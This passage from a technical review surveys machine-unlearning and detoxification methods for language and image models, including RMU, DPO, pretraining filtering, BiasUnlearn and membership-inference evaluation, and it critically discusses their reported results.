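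The results are stronger evidence that RMU is poorly suited to toxicity than that the new loss works for the intended reason. The loss at the late layers rose sharply during training in Olmo and exceeded 80 at some late layers in Qwen, so the features there did not become perpendicular to the toxic direction. The probes and the classifier that judged the outputs were also trained on the same labelled dataset, which may favour the method. Even if toxic text had a dot product of zero with the toxic direction, a new probe could still detect it. For example, if harmless text had a dot product of −2, the probe could distinguish the two.

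An earlier study of GPT-2, *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), found that toxicity looked similar across layers. It compared the words that each layer's toxic directions made more likely, while Atil and colleagues compared the directions themselves. Two layers can make the same insults more likely through different directions. Both studies found that changes to later layers were useful.

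### Forgetting that spreads to other harms

Yao and colleagues' method also worked on harmful prompts outside the forget set, but those prompts came from the same dataset, so they are a weak test of whether the forgetting generalizes.

*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) found that forgetting can extend to types of harm outside the forget set. In one example, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B would write "criminal" in a harmful answer outside the forget set fell from 0.51 to 0.00004 after unlearning. The paper suggests this happens because the model represents many kinds of harmful answer similarly and because such answers share phrases. The model also became less likely to write one of these phrases, "Here's a plan", which is harmless in most contexts.

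*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides stronger evidence that different types of harmful output share a mechanism. The researchers identified the weights that mattered most for one type of harm and set them to zero. Pruning the weights for writing malware also greatly reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, with little effect on ordinary abilities. The researchers had first disabled the model's refusals and written the start of its answers, so the drop was not due to more refusals.

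This could be consistent with the finding that toxicity is spread over almost all neurons. Yang and colleagues measured what DPO changes when a model continues a rude sentence, while the pruning study measured what a model needs to comply with a harmful request. A small set of weights could be necessary for harmful answers even if DPO reduces toxicity by adjusting many others.

Unlearning can also spread in ways that make a model worse. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models to forget their refusals on one subject, either cybersecurity or safety, and then measured refusals on seven subjects, including toxicity and bias. Refusals also fell on untargeted subjects, and fell further when the forgotten refusals were about safety. Adding a small amount of retained data from the affected subjects largely restored the refusals there. A developer who wants a model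 to stop refusing harmless questions about computer security could therefore make it more willing to write abuse.

Another limit is that unlearning in one language may not fully carry over to others. *Learn and Unlearn* (2024) tried to make models forget false news stories. When the stories came from training text in another language, unlearning them in English removed 90% of the false answers to English prompts, but the early reduction for prompts in the stories' own language was only 55%. Forget data split evenly between English and the other language worked in both. If toxic language behaves the same way, an English forget set could leave a model abusive in Turkish, and an English evaluation would not reveal it.

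### Filtering before training or removing afterwards

The alternative is to keep toxic text out of the training data. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple filters that remove particular websites or explicit profanity. The paper also found that safety measures worked better in normal use if they began at the start of training or a fifth of the way through than if they began later.

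Filtering has drawbacks besides the filters' errors. A 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on filtered text were worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most fields. Rewriting toxic passages keeps more of their content than filtering them out. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) showed that a general language model can do the rewriting without special training. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on rewritten text were much less toxic, but that the rewriting could flatten style and lose sarcasm or strong emotion.

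Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, made the strongest case against filtering. They argue that a model needs to see enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from everything else, and that a separate representation is easier to suppress. They define the entanglement of a feature with direction v as its largest overlap with any other feature's direction,

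E = max |v · v′|,

where all directions have length 1. If toxicity points along (1, 0) and sarcasm along (0.8, 0.6), the entanglement is 0.8, and pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from sarcasm. In a tiny artificial network with more features than dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it.

For the main experiment, they trained models with about a billion weights on roughly 20 billion tokens from C4, a filtered collection of web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so any difference between the models came from the added posts. They then tried several treatments, including steering, which shifts the model's internal features away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets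 of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

| Training data | Treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% from 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| C4 only | medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% from 4chan | weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
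| C4 only | strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan posts was clearly more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. After DPO, it was much less toxic than the C4-only model, at almost the same loss. With steering, when the two models had similar losses, the 4chan model did far better on ToxiGen but about the same on RealToxicityPrompts. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, it was only slightly less toxic, scoring 25.8 against 28.0 on RealToxicityPrompts. The benefit of steering and DPO began to shrink when toxic text made up more than about 10–15% of the training data.

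Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the 4chan model and 46% against the other model, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, it succeeded on at least 80% against both.

The experiment is good evidence that filtering can make later detoxification harder, at least in a small model with one source of toxic text. It doesn't show what developers of much larger models should do, and Li and colleagues say that the right share of toxic training data has to be found by testing. Whether to filter also depends on who controls the finished model. A company that runs its own chatbot can keep the steering on, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can turn the steering off, which raises the 4chan model's score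 on RealToxicityPrompts from 31.2 to 46.1.

Filtering doesn't guarantee clean output either. The C4 model scored 31.2 despite being trained on almost no toxic text, so the earlier assumption that a generator reproduces the share of toxic comments in its data is too simple for prompts that invite abuse. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators trained on no unsafe pictures still produced some unsafe images, which made up 23.1% of outputs in one version trained on real photographs. The likely reason is that a generator can combine harmless elements into something unsafe. Later fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised the unsafe rate in every case, so the benefit of filtering can also shrink.

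Some researchers keep the toxic text and label it, an approach that resembles Quark's reward tokens but starts during pretraining. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea. Its MANCELLE-3B model receives a description of the coming passage through a separate channel, built from 844 groups of features. The text can't alter that channel, so an abusive prompt can't overwrite the developer's setting. The model resisted such prompts much better than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and matched it on ordinary steering, with less than 5% as much training text. The method has to be in place before training begins, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

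Developers can act both before and after training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a current model whose developers did both. They filtered sexual and other unsuitable content and sensitive personal information out of the pretraining text. They then trained one copy of the model for general ability and another to follow safety principles, and taught the final model to imitate both. They plan to add filters for individual kinds of harm to later models.

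## Removing social bias, and the bias that removal can cause

The goal in removing a social bias is a balance, unlike in removing toxic text, where the developer wants the model to write as little of it as possible. Suppose a model is more likely to write "nurse" in a sentence about a woman than in the same sentence about a man. The developer wants the two probabilities to be equal, and a method that keeps shifting them in the same direction after that point will create the opposite bias.

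The forget set is also harder to choose, because a bias is often a diffuse association that can't be traced to particular documents. Researchers usually write pairs of sentences that express a stereotype and its opposite, then train the finished model on them. This changes the model's behaviour but does not remove any known training data.

### How BiasUnlearn works

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, present a method called BiasUnlearn. It trains on StereoSet, a collection of test items about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item has a stereotyped version, an anti-stereotyped version and an unrelated one that makes little sense in context. The stereotypes form the forget set and the anti-stereotypes form the retain set. The method minimises

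0.4 · L_forget + 0.4 · L_retain + 0.2 · L_KL.

L_retain is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the anti-stereotypes, so reducing it makes them more likely. L_KL keeps the model's probabilities on the unrelated sentences close to the original model's. L_forget comes from negative preference optimisation (NPO), a more stable relative of gradient ascent. If r is the current model's probability for a stereotype divided by the original model's, L_forget is the average of

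(2/β) · ln(1 + r^β),

where β is a constant. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes the stereotype's probability down as hard as gradient ascent would. As r falls, the push fades. With β = 1, a stereotype that has become ten times less likely gets only 18% of the original push, whereas gradient ascent never eases off.

Each update uses 4 stereotypes and 28 anti-stereotypes, because the larger retain batch repairs damage from the forgetting. But L_forget and L_retain both move the model away from the stereotype, so neither stops it at the balance point. The researchers therefore add a few anti-stereotypes to the forget set. These differ from the matching stereotypes by only about a word, so training the model to forget both at once makes some of the weight changes cancel.

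They also check the model on a small development set during training. If the model starts to favour anti-stereotypes for one type of bias, such as religion, the program swaps the forget and retain sets for that type. Training stops once every type is within two points of balance. But the development set has only 50 items per type, so a perfectly balanced model's score would typically vary by about seven points through chance alone, and some of the swaps are probably responses to noise.

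BiasUnlearn freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional weights using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It needs only a few hundred updates.

### Stereotype scores and language ability

StereoSet's stereotype score is the percentage of items on which a model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. Its language score is the percentage of items on which the model ranks a meaningful sentence above an unrelated one. The original models had language scores between 92 and 94. The table gives the overall stereotype scores, with the change in language score in brackets.

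| Model | Original | Fine-tuning on anti-stereotypes | BiasEdit | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.7 | 54.3 (+3.0) | 53.9 (−2.6) | 50.8 (−0.2) |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.3 | 52.6 (+3.6) | 54.2 (−3.1) | 50.6 (−0.3) |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2 | 47.6 (+1.7) | 45.9 (−13.6) | 49.9 (−1.4) |
| Llama3-8B | 67.7 | 55.2 (+4.3) | 45.2 (−26.1) | 51.7 (−0.4) |

BiasEdit is a model-editing method that uses a small extra network to calculate changes to selected weights. It came within five points of the balanced score of 50 on every model, but it seriously damaged the two larger ones. After editing, Llama3-8B ranked the meaningful sentence first on only about 68% of items. BiasUnlearn came closer to 50 and barely changed the language score. The comparison comes from the BiasUnlearn paper, although it used BiasEdit's official code and settings.

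Simply fine-tuning on the anti-stereotypes was a stronger competitor to BiasUnlearn than Dianqing Liu and colleagues suggest. StereoSet's combined measure multiplies the language score by min(s, 100 − s)/50, where s is the stereotype score. On GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning scored 91.09 and BiasUnlearn 91.08, and the two were also almost level on Mistral-7B. They argue that a rising language score is a sign of overfitting, since debiasing should not teach a model anything new about language.

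Results on a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, support these findings. It compares whole sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, and a score of 50 is again ideal. For religion, the original Mistral-7B scored 69.5. Fine-tuning made this slightly worse, at 71.4, while BiasUnlearn brought it to 51.4. Across the four models and three types of bias, every BiasUnlearn score was between 47 and 53.

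But the researchers used a different saved copy of each model for CrowS-Pairs than for StereoSet, so they have not shown that any one copy does well on both. StereoSet is also a fairly easy test for BiasUnlearn, because the method trained the models on about 12,600 other items from the same collection.

The method can easily go wrong when parts of it are removed. After 1,000 updates with the full method, GPT-2 Large had a stereotype score of 53.7 and a language score of 93.0. Without L_retain, the language score fell to 57.7, not far above chance. The stereotype score overshot to 43.1 without L_KL, and to 44.7 without the anti-stereotypes in the forget set. If these tests still used swapping, it was not enough by itself to prevent the bias from reversing.

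An earlier study, *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024), compared the task-vector subtraction that Ilharco and colleagues used for toxicity with another existing method, partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU), which changes only the weights that respond most differently to two versions of a sentence. Task vectors worked better, reducing the bias score of LLaMA-2 7B by 11.8% with little loss of language ability. BiasUnlearn reduced stereotype scores by 12 to 16 points, or 19–24% of their starting values, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

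Some researchers don't treat overshooting as a failure. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) applied a form of representation misdirection to StereoSet and counted a lower stereotype rate and a higher anti-stereotype rate as less bias. Mistral-7B's stereotype rate fell from 60.8% to 36.6% of items, and its anti-stereotype rate rose from 31.4% to 53.5%. Excluding unrelated choices, the stereotype's share fell from 66% to 41%, or from 16 points above an even split to 9 below it.

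### Moving the fix to another model

BiasUnlearn stores its changes as separate weights, so Dianqing Liu and colleagues could train them on a base model and then add them to a chatbot made from the same base. This reduced the stereotype score from 66.0 to 50.8 for the chat version of Llama3-8B, and from 65.2 to 53.6 for the chat version of Mistral-7B. A developer with many chatbots built on one base model might therefore need to train these weights only once.

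The researchers conclude that the biases form in pretraining and that ordinary fine-tuning cannot modify them. The first claim is plausible, since the base and chat versions had similar initial scores. The second is too strong. The transfer shows only that the same correction works on both versions, and chat training was never designed to remove these stereotypes, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that fine-tuning cannot.

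These models are now several generations old. *MASCRDM* (2026) has since adapted BiasUnlearn to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for a newer system.

### Dropping toxic sentences before training

BiasUnlearn starts from a finished model and needs someone to write down the stereotypes. Another approach is to remove text that may teach them and train again, but this takes far too much computation to test on a large model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) uses very small models instead. They resemble BERT, the early language model from the LEACE experiments, but learn from only 100 million words, including speech to children, subtitles, books and Wikipedia. One training run takes about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

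Classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences in this collection as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of them and agreed that the vast majority were. They then trained models on three altered versions of the text and compared them with a model trained on the original:

- With the toxic sentences dropped, measured bias fell significantly and language ability fell slightly.
- With the toxic sentences rewritten by Llama-3.3-70B to keep their meaning, bias fell only a little and language ability rose slightly.
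- With the same number of non-toxic sentences dropped, language ability fell as much as in the first version, but bias fell less.

The bias score was the average of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores. The third version matters because better language models tend to score as more biased. The correlation between ability and bias was 0.83 across nine small models of this kind, so anything that makes a model worse might appear to reduce its bias. Dropping harmless sentences reduced ability by the same amount but did not reduce bias as much, so lost ability cannot explain the whole effect.

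The experiment is good evidence that something in those sentences contributes to stereotypes in a small model, but it is less clear that toxicity is responsible. If hostile wording were the cause, rewriting the sentences should have helped almost as much as dropping them. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama's rewrites may have introduced its own style and biases. The rewrites may also have kept the associations, since a polite version of an insult about women drivers still links women with bad driving.

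Toxic sentences probably mention women or minorities more often than average, so dropping these sentences removes more text about those groups. A stricter control would drop harmless sentences that mention the same groups equally often. The researchers show the changes only as curves and report repeated runs only for a different experiment, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap could be chance.

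In that other experiment, the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which made the collection 59% larger. This curbed the bias, while adding the same number of random duplicates reduced it only slightly. Male words had been about twice as common as female ones, and the swapped copies corrected the imbalance without deleting anything the model could learn from.

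It is an open question whether any of this applies to large models. Trhlik and colleagues tried debiasing methods on both BERT and their small model, and the resulting changes in bias and ability had a correlation of 0.98 between the two. But they compared only a handful of methods, none of which removed toxic text before training. BERT is also tiny by current standards and fills in missing words instead of writing text. The researchers recommend small models for finding promising ideas and say the results still need testing on larger ones. A large model may learn the same stereotypes from many other sources, so removing toxic sentences may achieve less.

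Li and colleagues found that training a model on some toxic text made it easier to detoxify afterwards. They measured toxicity, not stereotypes, so both findings could be right, in which case a developer would face a trade-off.

### Correcting labels without silencing a group

Wrong labels can bias a moderation classifier. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* created such a case with ToxiGen, a dataset of about 250,000 machine-generated sentences about 13 social groups, roughly half of them toxic. The researchers relabelled every toxic sentence about LGBTQ people as normal, then trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to classify the sentences. The resulting classifier classified most abuse of LGBTQ people as normal.

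The forget set was the toxic sentences wrongly labeled "normal". Harmless sentences about LGBTQ people use many of the same words and are also labeled "normal", so teaching the classifier that the mislabeled sentences are toxic tends to make it treat the harmless ones as toxic too. The researchers therefore split the retain set into harmless sentences about LGBTQ people and everything else, and trained in two stages.

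The first stage ignores the harmless LGBTQ sentences. It increases the loss on the forget set, L_f, while holding the loss on everything else, L_other, at its original value. If g is the amount by which L_other has risen, the program minimises

−L_f + λg + (μ/2)g²,

and after each step it adds μg to λ. With μ = 10, a rise of 0.02 in L_other increases λ by 0.2, so the penalty keeps growing until the damage is repaired. Nobody has to choose the balance between forgetting and retaining in advance.

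The second stage restores accuracy on the harmless LGBTQ sentences. It calculates the weight change that would improve this accuracy most, then removes any part that would affect L_f or L_other. If this change is (3, 4) and L_f depends only on the first weight, the program applies (0, 4).

This protects the average loss on the forget set, but individual losses can still change. For example, if two toxic sentences each have a loss of 3, and one falls to 0.1 while the other rises to 5.9, the average is still 3, yet the classifier now gives the first a 90% chance of being normal. So the researchers also penalise changes in the spread of losses. They sort the losses from before and after, pair them in order and average the squared differences (the squared Wasserstein-2 distance), here 8.41. In the aquarium-fish experiment described earlier, the network recognised 19% of the forgotten training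 pictures without this penalty and none with it.

The table shows results on new sentences. GDR is another method that adjusts training steps when forgetting and retaining conflict.

| Method | Toxic LGBTQ sentences still labelled normal | Harmless LGBTQ sentences labelled correctly | Other sentences labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 78.1% | 95.5% | 85.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.7% | 92.4% | 84.7% |
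| SCRUB | 57.7% | 90.7% | 80.0% |
| SalUn | 12.4% | 57.6% | 81.1% |
| GDR | 19.8% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Two-stage method | 14.3% | 85.9% | 85.2% |

SalUn, which has no special protection, assigns a random "wrong" label. With only two labels, this is always "toxic", which is correct here. SalUn fixed most of the errors but then flagged 42% of harmless sentences about LGBTQ people as toxic. The two-stage method fixed almost as many errors and did far less damage. Its lead over GDR is less certain, because GDR's results varied by about five points between runs.

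Even with the two-stage method, the share of harmless LGBTQ sentences that the classifier wrongly flagged rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. On a website, this would mean removing about three times as many ordinary posts by or about gay people, whom the method is supposed to protect, in order to catch the abuse. Part of the increase may be unavoidable, since the original classifier did well on these sentences by calling nearly everything about LGBTQ people normal. Comparison with a classifier trained on the correct labels would show how much of the increase is unavoidable, but the main results don't include one.

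### When deletion requests come from one group

Removal can also create a bias even when the developer never intended to change how the model treats anyone. If many deletion requests come from one group, the model has fewer examples of that group left to learn from. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to request deletion.

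De Min and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. One was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to predict whether a person has blond hair. Blond men made up 0.8% of the training pictures, and the original network classified only 41% of them correctly. After the researchers removed 90% of the blond men and retrained, accuracy on new pictures of blond men fell by about 20 percentage points. Removing the same share of women without blond hair, the largest group, did much less harm.

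In this case the retrained model is itself unfair, so an unlearning method that matched it perfectly would meet the usual standard and still be unfair.

The remedy is to use the group's remaining examples more often. The program weights each remaining example by its group's original size divided by its current size, then draws examples in proportion to their weights. If deletions reduce 1,000 pictures of blond men to 500, each remaining picture gets a weight of 2, while pictures from untouched groups keep a weight of 1. The program then draws pictures of blond men as often as before, without using any deleted ones. The weights depend on how many people in each group asked for deletion, but that is unlikely to identify anyone.

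De Min and colleagues also designed MIU, an approximate method that avoids retraining. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, here how much the network's features reveal about a picture's group. A small second network T estimates it. T receives a picture's features z with either the correct group g or a randomly chosen one g′, and learns to score the correct pairs higher. The estimate is

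M = average of T(z, g) − ln(average of e^T(z, g′)).

If the features reveal nothing about the group, T cannot tell the pairs apart and M is about zero. MIU then minimises

L_retain + M_forget + λ · (M_retain − M_original)².

L_retain is the cross-entropy loss on the reweighted retain set. M_forget is the estimate for the forgotten pictures. Each group combines the label with the personal attribute, as in "blond" and "man", so lowering M_forget removes what the network learned about both. The last term protects accuracy on each group by keeping the features of retained pictures as informative about groups as they were in the original network.

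For the table, the researchers removed half the pictures of one group, then measured accuracy on new pictures of that group. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the group was waterbirds photographed on land. In FairFace, the task is to estimate age, and the group was Black people in their twenties.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 40.6% | 56.6% | 71.2% |
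| Retrained | 34.4% | 49.4% | 58.7% |
| Retrained with reweighting | 41.3% | 51.6% | 69.6% |
| SalUn | 30.6% | 39.3% | 60.3% |
| SCRUB | 35.9% | 41.7% | 61.3% |
| SCRUB with reweighting | 43.0% | 44.3% | 70.2% |
| MIU without reweighting | 36.3% | 53.8% | 66.1% |
| MIU with reweighting | 41.3% | 53.7% | 70.3% |

Most of the improvement on the two larger datasets came from reweighting, which restored nearly all the lost accuracy after retraining and helped SCRUB about as much as MIU. MIU had a clear advantage only on Waterbirds, where the forget set contained fewer than 30 pictures, so the results are noisy. Reweighting helped less there, probably because the network overfitted to the few pictures that remained.

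Reweighting also changes what counts as successful forgetting. The plain retrained network was right on 57.8% of the deleted FairFace pictures and the reweighted one on 69.3%, though neither had trained on them. A method that scored 69% would seem to have forgotten too little when compared with the plain network, but the right amount when compared with the reweighted one.

The main practical obstacle is that the developer must know every person's group. A company that receives deletion requests may have no record of the requesters' ethnicity, and collecting it to protect them would create a new privacy problem. The method has also been tried only on classifiers, and a language model's training text has no list of groups to count.

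### Bias from removing a concept

A network that has forgotten a whole category can mistake its members for those of a similar one, for example by labelling cats as dogs. When the categories are groups of people, such errors may be offensive. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to sort faces into young women, young men, old women and old men. When they disabled the caption for young women, the model mostly labelled young women as old women, because it represents faces of the same gender as more alike than faces of the same age.

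This is weak evidence about unlearning, since the researchers changed no training data and disabling a caption is much like blocking a label. They also subtracted the direction typical of young women from the features, much as INLP does. One version of CLIP still classified 64% of young women correctly afterwards, and its accuracy fell by 30 points on young men and 34 points on old men.

*Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning* found that some methods for removing sexual content from image generators increased the generators' existing biases by up to six times, because the methods trained on generated images that were themselves biased. Fan and colleagues also used generated images when they removed nudity with SalUn. A developer who does this should check who appears in the generated images as well as whether they are clothed.

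### What stereotype scores measure

A social bias can affect how a model describes groups or how it treats them. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test descriptions by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to prepared sentences. De Min and colleagues test treatment by measuring whether a classifier is equally accurate across groups. Treatment matters more to someone applying for a job or a loan, and a better stereotype score doesn't guarantee better treatment. Trhlik and colleagues cite two studies that found only a limited correlation between such scores and bias in actual tasks.

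A model that scores 50 can also still be biased. Suppose a test has 50 items about Muslims and 50 about Christians. A model that chose the stereotype on every item about Muslims and the anti-stereotype on every item about Christians would score 50. The score also doesn't measure how strong each preference is, so a stereotype with 51% of the probability counts the same as one with 99%. A method can therefore improve the score a lot by reversing many slight preferences for the stereotype while leaving the strongest ones unchanged.

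Trhlik and colleagues found a positive but limited correlation between the two benchmarks, which is why they averaged them. The correlation is limited partly because StereoSet divides people by nationality, while CrowS-Pairs divides them by skin colour. Many countries, ethnic groups and religions appear in neither benchmark, and BiasUnlearn may do nothing for people whom its training items never mention.

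Tests of free writing are closer to what users see. Dianqing Liu and colleagues had the chat version of Llama3-8B continue passages and used GPT-4 to judge whether the results were biased. After BiasUnlearn, the biased share fell from 0.50 to 0.25 for gender and from 0.42 to 0.26 for race. In conversations, it fell from 0.21 to 0.13 for race but only from 0.22 to 0.21 for gender, even though the model's gender stereotype score on StereoSet had dropped from 68 to a nearly balanced 49.

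They also used BBQ, a set of questions that often lack the information needed to answer them. In one, a man and a woman interview an engineer, and the model must say which of them was unable to ask technical questions. The original chatbot chose the woman. After BiasUnlearn, it correctly replied that there was no way to know. This test is closer to a harmful decision than ranking two sentences is, but it still only covers answers to written questions. A company that uses a model to screen job applications would learn more by submitting the same application under different names and comparing the results.

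## Testing whether the removal worked

A good stereotype score shows that a model ranks some sentences more evenly, but not whether anything has left its weights. Researchers check removals with five main kinds of test, and each suits a different aim:

- Accuracy on the forget set shows whether the model still gives its old answers. The target is zero for a whole class. For a few listed examples, it is whatever a retrained model would score.
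- Distance from a retrained model, measured by KL divergence for instance, can check any deletion, provided the retrained model left out the right data.
- A membership inference attack checks whether the model still treats the listed examples differently from examples it never saw.
- Toxicity and bias scores on fresh prompts check whether a behaviour has stopped.
- A little further training checks how easily the behaviour comes back, which matters most when outsiders will have the weights.

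In the earlier example, reviewers flagged 2,000 of the 10,000 toxic comments in a set of one million. The invented figures below compare the original language model with three attempts to fix it. The fresh prompts invite abuse, so even a model trained on no toxic comments writes some.

| Model | Flagged comments it can complete word for word | Accuracy of a membership attack on flagged comments | Toxic replies to fresh prompts | Toxic replies after training on ten toxic comments |
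|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 70% | 20% | 21% |
| Retrained without the 2,000 flagged comments | 0% | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Original, trained to avoid insults | 0% | 65% | 3% | 17% |
| Retrained without all 10,000 toxic comments | 0% | 50% | 4% | 6% |

All three attempts pass the test in the first column. Retraining without the flagged comments is perfect untraining, so the membership attack does no better than guessing. The model is still almost as abusive as before, though. Training the model to avoid insults gives the lowest toxicity on fresh prompts, but the attack can still identify many of the flagged comments, and ten toxic comments bring back most of the abuse.

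The result of a KL divergence test would depend on the comparison model. The model retrained without the flagged comments has zero divergence, apart from random variation, from a model trained on the other 998,000 comments, but a large divergence from one trained only on the 990,000 harmless comments.

### Running a membership inference attack

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe the attack as a game:

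1. A tester trains a network and makes it unlearn the forget set.
2. The tester flips a coin and picks either an example from the forget set or one that the network never saw.
3. The attacker receives the example and the unlearned network, and guesses which kind of example it is.

If unlearning worked perfectly, no attacker could be right more than half the time. But an attack's failure does not prove that unlearning worked, because a weak attack can fail on a network that has forgotten very little.

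To prepare, the attacker trains "shadow models" on similar data, makes them unlearn some examples, and records their outputs on forgotten and unseen examples. The kind of attack that takes less compute learns a single rule from these records, such as a cut-off on the network's confidence, and applies it to every example. The stronger kind, U-LiRA, learns a separate rule for each example. Kurmanji and colleagues used an attack of each kind in their SCRUB experiments.

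Suppose the example is the photographer's hairless cat. In shadow models that trained on the picture and then unlearned it, the score for "cat" averages 2. In shadow models that never saw it, the score averages 1. Both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the network under attack gives a score of 1.9, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

exp[((1.9 − 1)² − (1.9 − 2)²) / (2 · 0.5²)] = e^1.6 ≈ 5,

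so the score is about five times as likely if the network once trained on the picture. An attack with one cut-off for all cats could easily miss this, because 1.9 might be a low score for an ordinary cat, seen or unseen.

Hayes and colleagues found that the less computationally demanding attacks used in most unlearning papers substantially overstate how much privacy unlearning provides, for both image classifiers and language models. Networks also forget different examples at different speeds, so stopping at any point leaves some examples under-forgotten and others over-forgotten. This is a problem for SCRUB's rewind step, which picks one saved copy of the model for the whole forget set.

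Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Hayes and colleagues found that two leading methods, one of them by Kurmanji and colleagues, increased privacy leakage for more than half of the retained training examples. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect even when the developer retrains from scratch. An existing attack recognised 80.27% of the retained CIFAR-10 pictures as training data before the removal and 90.87% afterwards. These figures don't account for false alarms, so an attack that labelled every picture as training data would score 100%.

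Their own attack is better evidence. It compares a model's answers before and after unlearning, and sorts examples into forgotten, retained and unseen. On Tiny ImageNet it sorted 95.6% of examples correctly, even though the unlearning method was sharded retraining, which is exact. A successful attack of this kind therefore means that someone who can query both the old and new models can work out whose data the developer deleted, not that the removal failed.

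### Where a forgotten class should go

Ordinary membership attacks are a poor test of class removal because they look mainly at the forgotten label. They ignore where the remaining probability goes, although a network retrained without automobiles labels most of them as trucks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, in the December 2025 dissertation *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, built a stronger attack on this pattern. It works as follows:

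1. Retrain a few networks without automobiles.
2. For each remaining class, train a simple classifier to recognise its members from the network's score for that class alone. For trucks, it learns which truck scores are typical of trucks and which of other pictures.
3. Apply each classifier to unseen pictures of automobiles. The class that accepts the most automobiles is the nearest neighbour.
4. Repeat the test for that class on the unlearned network, and compare the two results.

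The retrained networks classified 89.6% of automobiles as trucks, compared with 8.8% after SCRUB and 5.2% after SalUn. Both methods reduced accuracy on automobiles to zero, but neither produced a network that behaved like a retrained one. SalUn probably differs because it trains on random wrong labels, which don't favor trucks.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues give a fuller comparison on CIFAR-10 in their paper on the same attack. The table's ordinary attack column gives the share of forgotten pictures that the attack classified as unseen. The U-LiRA column shows how often an attacker could tell an unlearned network's answers from a retrained network's, so 50% is ideal. All the methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class below 1%.

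| Method | Accuracy on other classes | Ordinary attack | Pass as nearest class | U-LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.8% | 100% | 95.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 85.6% | 96.5% | 84.8% | 72.6% |
| SVD edit | 94.2% | 97.2% | 67.2% | 79.3% |
| ℓ1-sparse | 93.2% | 100% | 14.2% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 91.1% | 85.0% | 10.2% | 71.9% |
| SalUn | 92.1% | 96.3% | 9.6% | 97.5% |
| Tilted reweighting | 94.3% | 97.7% | 95.8% | 71.1% |

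The proposed fix, tilted reweighting, estimates what a retrained network would answer and trains the original network to give those answers. It starts by deleting the forgotten label's probability and scaling up the rest, which gives p̃. It then shifts probability towards similar classes:

q(y) = p̃(y) · e^(β·s_y) / Σ p̃(j) · e^(β·s_j),

where s_y measures how similar class y is to the forgotten one and the sum runs over the remaining classes. The similarity comes from the weights behind each label in the network's final layer, and β was 10 in all the main experiments.

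In the earlier cat example, rescaling gave 50% to "dog" and 50% to "other", while the retrained model gave 80% and 20%. If the similarities were 0.2 for "dog" and 0.05 for "other", tilting would give 82% and 18%. The KL divergence from the retrained model would fall from 0.193 nats to about 0.001. Training then uses q as the target for forgotten pictures and the true labels for retained ones.

The dissertation reports that the fix closes 46% of the gap between the best earlier method and retraining on the nearest-class test, and 19% of the corresponding gap on U-LiRA. The best earlier method on the nearest-class test was plain fine-tuning, which lost about nine points of accuracy on the other classes. The 19% comes from a variant that updates only two randomly chosen layers and scored 67.7%. The full version barely beat SCRUB on U-LiRA, though SCRUB did very badly on the nearest-class test.

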